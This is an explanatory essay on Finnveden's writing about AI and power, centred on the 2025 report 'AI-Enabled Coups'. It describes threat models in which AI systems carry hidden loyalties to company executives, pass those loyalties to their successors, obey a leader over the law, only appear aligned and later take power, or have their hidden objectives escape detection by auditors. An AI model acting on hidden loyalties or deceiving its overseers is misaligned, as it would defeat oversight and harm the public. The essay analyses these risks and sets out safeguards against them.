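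People may also find it easier to agree before they know what AI will conclude. Two political parties might each accept an AI system's forecasts of what a tax would do, since each expects to be right. Once the forecasts come out, the disappointed party has a reason to call the system biased. Finnveden therefore suggests setting up a non-partisan government agency for AI advice early, modeled on the US Congressional Budget Office. He also suggests regulating persuasion, for example by requiring AI systems that political campaigns pay for to cite sources and take the same position with every voter.

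Finnveden's later essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024) links epistemics more directly to moral reflection. AI could help people picture what a moral principle would lead to and forecast which ways of deliberating are likely to go wrong. It could also explain the factual causes of moral disagreements, so that people can decide which of their intuitions to trust.

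The essay also argues that early differences in the quality of thinking could persist and grow, because good thinking makes it easier to recognise better methods. AI companies might keep investing in forecasting and strategic analysis, or put nearly all their effort into technical research. It could also matter who gets good AI advice first. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get such advice at around the same time, so that they can check one another.

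Finnveden calls these "decent plausibility arguments", and they are no stronger than that. The point about investment relies partly on being able to imagine both futures, which Finnveden concedes "might just be a fact of my own ignorance". MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one encouraging result. Short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects lasting a couple of months. This suggests some entrenched beliefs can still change. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people surrounded by persuasive AI will become more stubborn and ignore good arguments along with bad ones.

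Finnveden expected much of the technical work on AI epistemics to stop mattering within a couple of years, as computing power grew and companies built better versions. Reputations and agreements therefore seem more likely to have lasting effects than any particular tool. Finnveden preferred technical projects that would become more useful with more computing power, such as having AI write forecasting questions and later check the answers. Finnveden also wanted experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. Some of these can't wait, because they need human participants, who already know what happened in the last ten years. With an AI system, researchers may be able to avoid this problem by training it only on old data and testing it on later events.

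### What has happened since

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimated that once AI did as much research as humans, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% a year for human research effort. A century of progress in a decade is a third of Finnveden's illustrative speed but twice the suggested limit.

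More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This supports the idea that AI can speed up its own development, but it is far from enough to show that the whole economy could grow 30 times as fast.

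Governments have begun to discuss the problem, though not in the form Finnveden proposed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. None limits how fast AI may advance or requires a country to get others' consent before starting an intelligence explosion. Britain hopes to secure agreement on the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

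## AI-enabled coups as a route to lasting power

Conventions, speed limits and promises between nations are useful only while power is divided among people who have to bargain with each other. Someone who used AI to seize a powerful state could stop bargaining. Finnveden has written about this danger since 2022 and co-wrote a full report on it in 2025.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Finnveden and colleagues discuss coups briefly in the 2022 report, where they consider why past governments didn't last. Some fell to invasion, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years, when Germany lost the war. Old age may matter less than one would expect. They mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If so, most dictators must fall for other reasons, and rebellion is an obvious one.

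They divide rebellions into two kinds. In one, the regime's essential supporters, such as the military or security forces, launch a coup or choose not to stop one. In the other, the rebels win even though those supporters oppose them throughout. If AI systems aligned with the regime's goal took over the critical jobs, the first kind could no longer happen. The second would become implausible once the regime was far more powerful than its population. Such a regime would have little need to censor its critics, because nothing they persuaded people to believe could threaten it.

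In that passage, loyal AI protects a government from coups, whereas in Finnveden's later work it helps people carry them out. Both can be true, because the result depends on whom the AI obeys. AI that put a constitution first would defend it against a president, but if the AI put the president first, nobody would be left to stop a president who broke it. The 2022 argument would then apply to the new regime, which would have no generals who could overthrow it.

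Finnveden's November 2023 memo raised the problem of AI systems trained to obey only a few people. Two months later, in the governance list published by Forethought, Finnveden described two routes to a coup. A company, or some of its executives or employees, might gain enough technology and cognitive power to overthrow a national government. Alternatively, AI might concentrate power inside an existing institution. Today a leader can't count on subordinates to help with a coup, because they can notice that something extraordinary is happening and decide for themselves. An AI system in the same job might obey without question. Even if its developers had trained it to follow the law, it might never have encountered a serious conflict between the law and its orders, so nobody could be sure which it would follow.

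Elsewhere in the list, which predates the 2025 report, Finnveden warns that bad actors might end up "seizing and maintaining indefinite power over the future" and using it badly, and offers policies against coups as one way to reduce that danger.

### What would make a coup easier

In their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson (the lead author), Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They stress that this is far beyond the AI of the time. They argue that three changes would make it easier for anyone who wanted to seize power to do so, but they make no claim about how many leaders would want to.

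The first is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Suppose a president wants an electoral commission to throw out valid votes from opposition districts. The order must pass through 20 officials, each with a 90% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A single refusal could lead to a leak and a court case.

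If the president has instead replaced all 20 with copies of one AI system, trained to put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality, the copies will probably all comply or all refuse. The president might also be able to find out which before giving the order. Asking human officials in advance is risky because any of them might talk, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could ask them whether military AI systems would support a coup. The 12% is probably too low for a real commission, since frightened officials tend to copy one another, but the example still shows how the president gains by replacing many people who could each refuse with a single AI system.

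Davidson and colleagues expect resistance before institutions adopt such systems. In one of their scenarios, officials resign and the press protests, but a popular president pushes ahead and the courts allow it. In another, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Finnveden described this conflict in 2024, and the scenario applies it to an army.

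The second change is that AI systems could have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve a ministry or an army while working for somebody else. It could be loyal to an official or a foreign government, but Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty to the next, and it could eventually reach the military. Even careful testing by an army might then be a search for a problem that began years earlier in a company's research department.

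This is the most speculative of the three. The authors say that researchers had so far trained only basic, easily discovered deception into AI systems, and that detection methods will improve too. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

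The third change is that a few people could have sole use of the most powerful AI. The report includes a rough estimate of how much labour this would give them. By 2030 the largest AI company might have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The copies would work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker, so they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people.

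Around 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. At the top of the range, one company would have 2,500 times as much labour as all of them, and at the bottom a quarter as much. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, partly because AI would make itself more efficient. Their scenario, in which a tiny group out-thinks everyone else, depends heavily on that judgement.

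It also depends on the leading company staying ahead. In separate work cited in the report, Davidson puts a 40% chance on better software alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company four months ahead of its rivals would then be years ahead in capability. But some evidence available in 2025 suggested that competition was increasing. A dataset of the most expensive models to train includes models from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since. The authors mention this but think rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation will probably reduce the number of groups.

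A plotter might not need to control much of the army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because other forces didn't intervene. With AI, a plotter might hack the machines that would otherwise intervene, or build a force of drones in secret, since no human workers would be there to report it. AI could also help a head of state use older methods, such as finding legal loopholes, watching opponents and enforcing the law selectively against them.

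### From a coup to lock-in

Davidson and colleagues spend little time on what happens long after a coup, but they say, citing the 2022 report, that its leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. They add that leaders who dominated the whole world could lock in their control, but if they held only one state, other countries could prevent it. Even then, nations might sign permanent treaties not to interfere with each other.

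After a coup, lock-in would take at least two more steps. The country would have to gain extreme dominance over the rest of the world, which the authors think very fast AI development might make possible. The country might stop others from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or keep growing faster than everyone else. The new ruler would then have to make the regime last, perhaps by gradually stabilising it.

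To keep power permanently, the ruler would also need AI systems that are aligned. Davidson and colleagues say that people might attempt a coup with AI that only appears to be on their side. Such a coup could succeed even with alignment unsolved, but the human leader would lose power if the systems later took it for themselves.

Hacking could also threaten the ruler. The 2022 report names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether anyone could threaten a dominant institution, because a very centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive. The 2025 report describes how a plotter could take over an automated army by finding weaknesses that many of its systems share. Neither report connects these points, but together they suggest that a ruler who came to power by hacking would have to worry about being overthrown the same way.

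The 2025 paper takes its claim about permanence from the 2022 lock-in report, but cites the political scientist Milan Svolik for its argument that even dictators rely on other people. Its account of loyal armies may have grown out of the few lines on rebellion in the 2022 report, but this is an inference from the order and similarity of the texts.

Carl Shulman co-wrote the 2022 report, and Finnveden thanks him for discussion at the end of the 2024 passage on coups. In his governance list, Finnveden also credits Shulman with the idea for the list of questions for AI companies, including what they would do if control of their systems could let someone launch a coup. Shulman did not co-write the 2025 report, but he is among the many people thanked in it for comments.

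### Safeguards

Many of the safeguards proposed in 2025 resemble those in Finnveden's list. The table compares four of them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

| Safeguard | Forethought's 2024 list | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Governments and other stakeholders oversee leading AI companies closely, up to nationalising them | Several branches of government oversee them, and partnership with private companies is preferable to nationalisation |
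| Access controls | Companies restrict access to the weights and review the training code | Companies also log internal use and make security strong enough to stop their own senior executives |
| Audits | Opposition parties and foreign allies might audit AI used by the government, army and police | Independent auditors examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties |
| Conflicting authorities | Developers decide in advance what AI should do in a long list of unclear cases, and train it accordingly | AI follows the law by default, and several independent groups test it for cases where it would still assist a coup |

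The biggest change concerns nationalisation. In 2024 Finnveden called strong oversight "the obvious solution" to the danger of a coup by a company. But a government that took over the leading AI companies would give its leaders the means for the second kind of coup. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. No outsider would know enough to audit such a project, and one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system the state used. If a government creates one anyway, they want legislators, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it. Appointments to the top posts might need the legislature's approval.

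This answers the objection that oversight strengthens the state's own leaders, but only if the other branches are independent. In a country whose ruling party controls the legislature and the courts, three overseers might all answer to the same person. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards are designed for democracies.

Finnveden had suggested letting opposition parties inspect the government's AI. The 2025 report instead proposes that if AI good at political strategy is too disruptive to release to the public, companies should still share it with representatives of all parties and with foreign governments. An opposition that could only inspect the president's system might discover a plot, but it would have a better chance of defeating the plot if it had equally good advice. Davidson and colleagues would share military capabilities much less widely, because terrorists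 or hostile states might obtain them, and would have several government bodies oversee these capabilities instead.

Some other proposals are more specific than those in the list. Armies should use AI from several independent companies to develop their weapons, and no one person should be able to command enough AI systems to stage a coup. Government AI should not serve a political party's interests. Companies should write such rules into their contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents that describe how their AI should behave.

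The rule that AI should follow the law leaves the hardest cases open. Two officials may each claim to be the lawful president. A leader may find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously, or give the AI false information about what has happened. Davidson and colleagues would want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. Even commanders who don't want power for themselves may dislike this, because the AI could refuse a legal order by mistake, perhaps in the middle of a war. Davidson and colleagues say they are very unsure which rules would work best, but that armies shouldn't deploy such AI until it is far more robust than it was in 2025, since one wrong response could be enough for a catastrophe.

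### Would the safeguards hold?

A leader close to absolute power might simply remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself. That is a fairly weak protection, because the government could buy from a more willing company or change the law. Their better reply is that many people might seize power only if they had an easy chance, so safeguards that prevent easy chances could stop most attempts even if a determined plotter could defeat them.

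Warnings about coups might also encourage them. Davidson and colleagues recognise that a person might seize power because they believe that not doing so would be disastrous. In one of their scenarios, the head of a national AI project, Nathan Reeves, fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. He secretly makes the military's new systems loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, his robots surround the White House. A president who suspected such a plan would have a reason to act first.

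"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have good reason to agree now that no small group should. The argument gets weaker as the winner becomes easier to predict. If one company were a year ahead of the others, its chief executive could be fairly confident of being the one in that position, and would have less reason to agree. An agreement is therefore most useful before anyone has a clear lead, and it would have to include ways for rivals to check each other.

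MacAskill and Moorhouse rejected the view that concentrated power might turn out well in good hands. The coup report gives another reason to doubt it. The ruler it describes replaces even close allies with loyal AI after winning, and could then think about ethics for centuries without meeting anyone whose disagreement mattered. The people most willing to take power illegally are also unlikely to be the ones most willing to change their minds. Finnveden's 2024 list includes screening people for important jobs at AI companies and not promoting those who seek power, though a coup by someone who passed a good screening test would still be illegitimate.

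### How others have used the argument

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has adopted much of the coup report's account. It ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, though below a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves, which it ranks first. *Extreme power concentration* describes a military coup in terms of loyal command structures, hidden loyalties and hacking, and includes a diagram caption that also appears in the coup report. It treats a secret military build-up separately, as something a group with an overwhelming advantage in skilled AI labour might do.

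80,000 Hours is concerned with a broader outcome, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It points out that no institution does that today, not even the most powerful government, so a successful coup in one country could still be a long way from it. Besides coups, AI might contribute by making a few people so rich that they could bypass existing institutions, and by leaving everyone else unable to understand what was happening or act together. The experts it consulted disagreed about which of the three mattered most.

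In its main scenario, an imaginary company called Apex AI gains three of the nine seats on a government council that controls American AI development. Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals and advise the public on whether to support them. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company could seize control openly in a coup, but they don't, because thousands of small recommendations have already given them what they want.

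Davidson and colleagues considered a similar possibility, in which a company legally buys up most of a country's resources, but left it out of their analysis. Their safeguards might do little against it. A rule that AI must follow the law wouldn't stop a company that broke no laws, although audits for hidden loyalties might reveal that its advice was biased. For people concerned about lock-in, the Apex case could be harder to deal with than a coup, because opponents might never see a moment to resist, as with the junta that secured its rule in stages.

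80,000 Hours is much less certain about the solution than about the importance of the problem. It says power might stay distributed if many companies could build equally good AI, or if an intelligence explosion never came or soon stalled. One of the main arguments it lists against working on the problem is that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI. It knows of only a few dozen people trying to reduce the danger and thinks those well placed to join them probably should. But because badly executed plans could make things worse, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.
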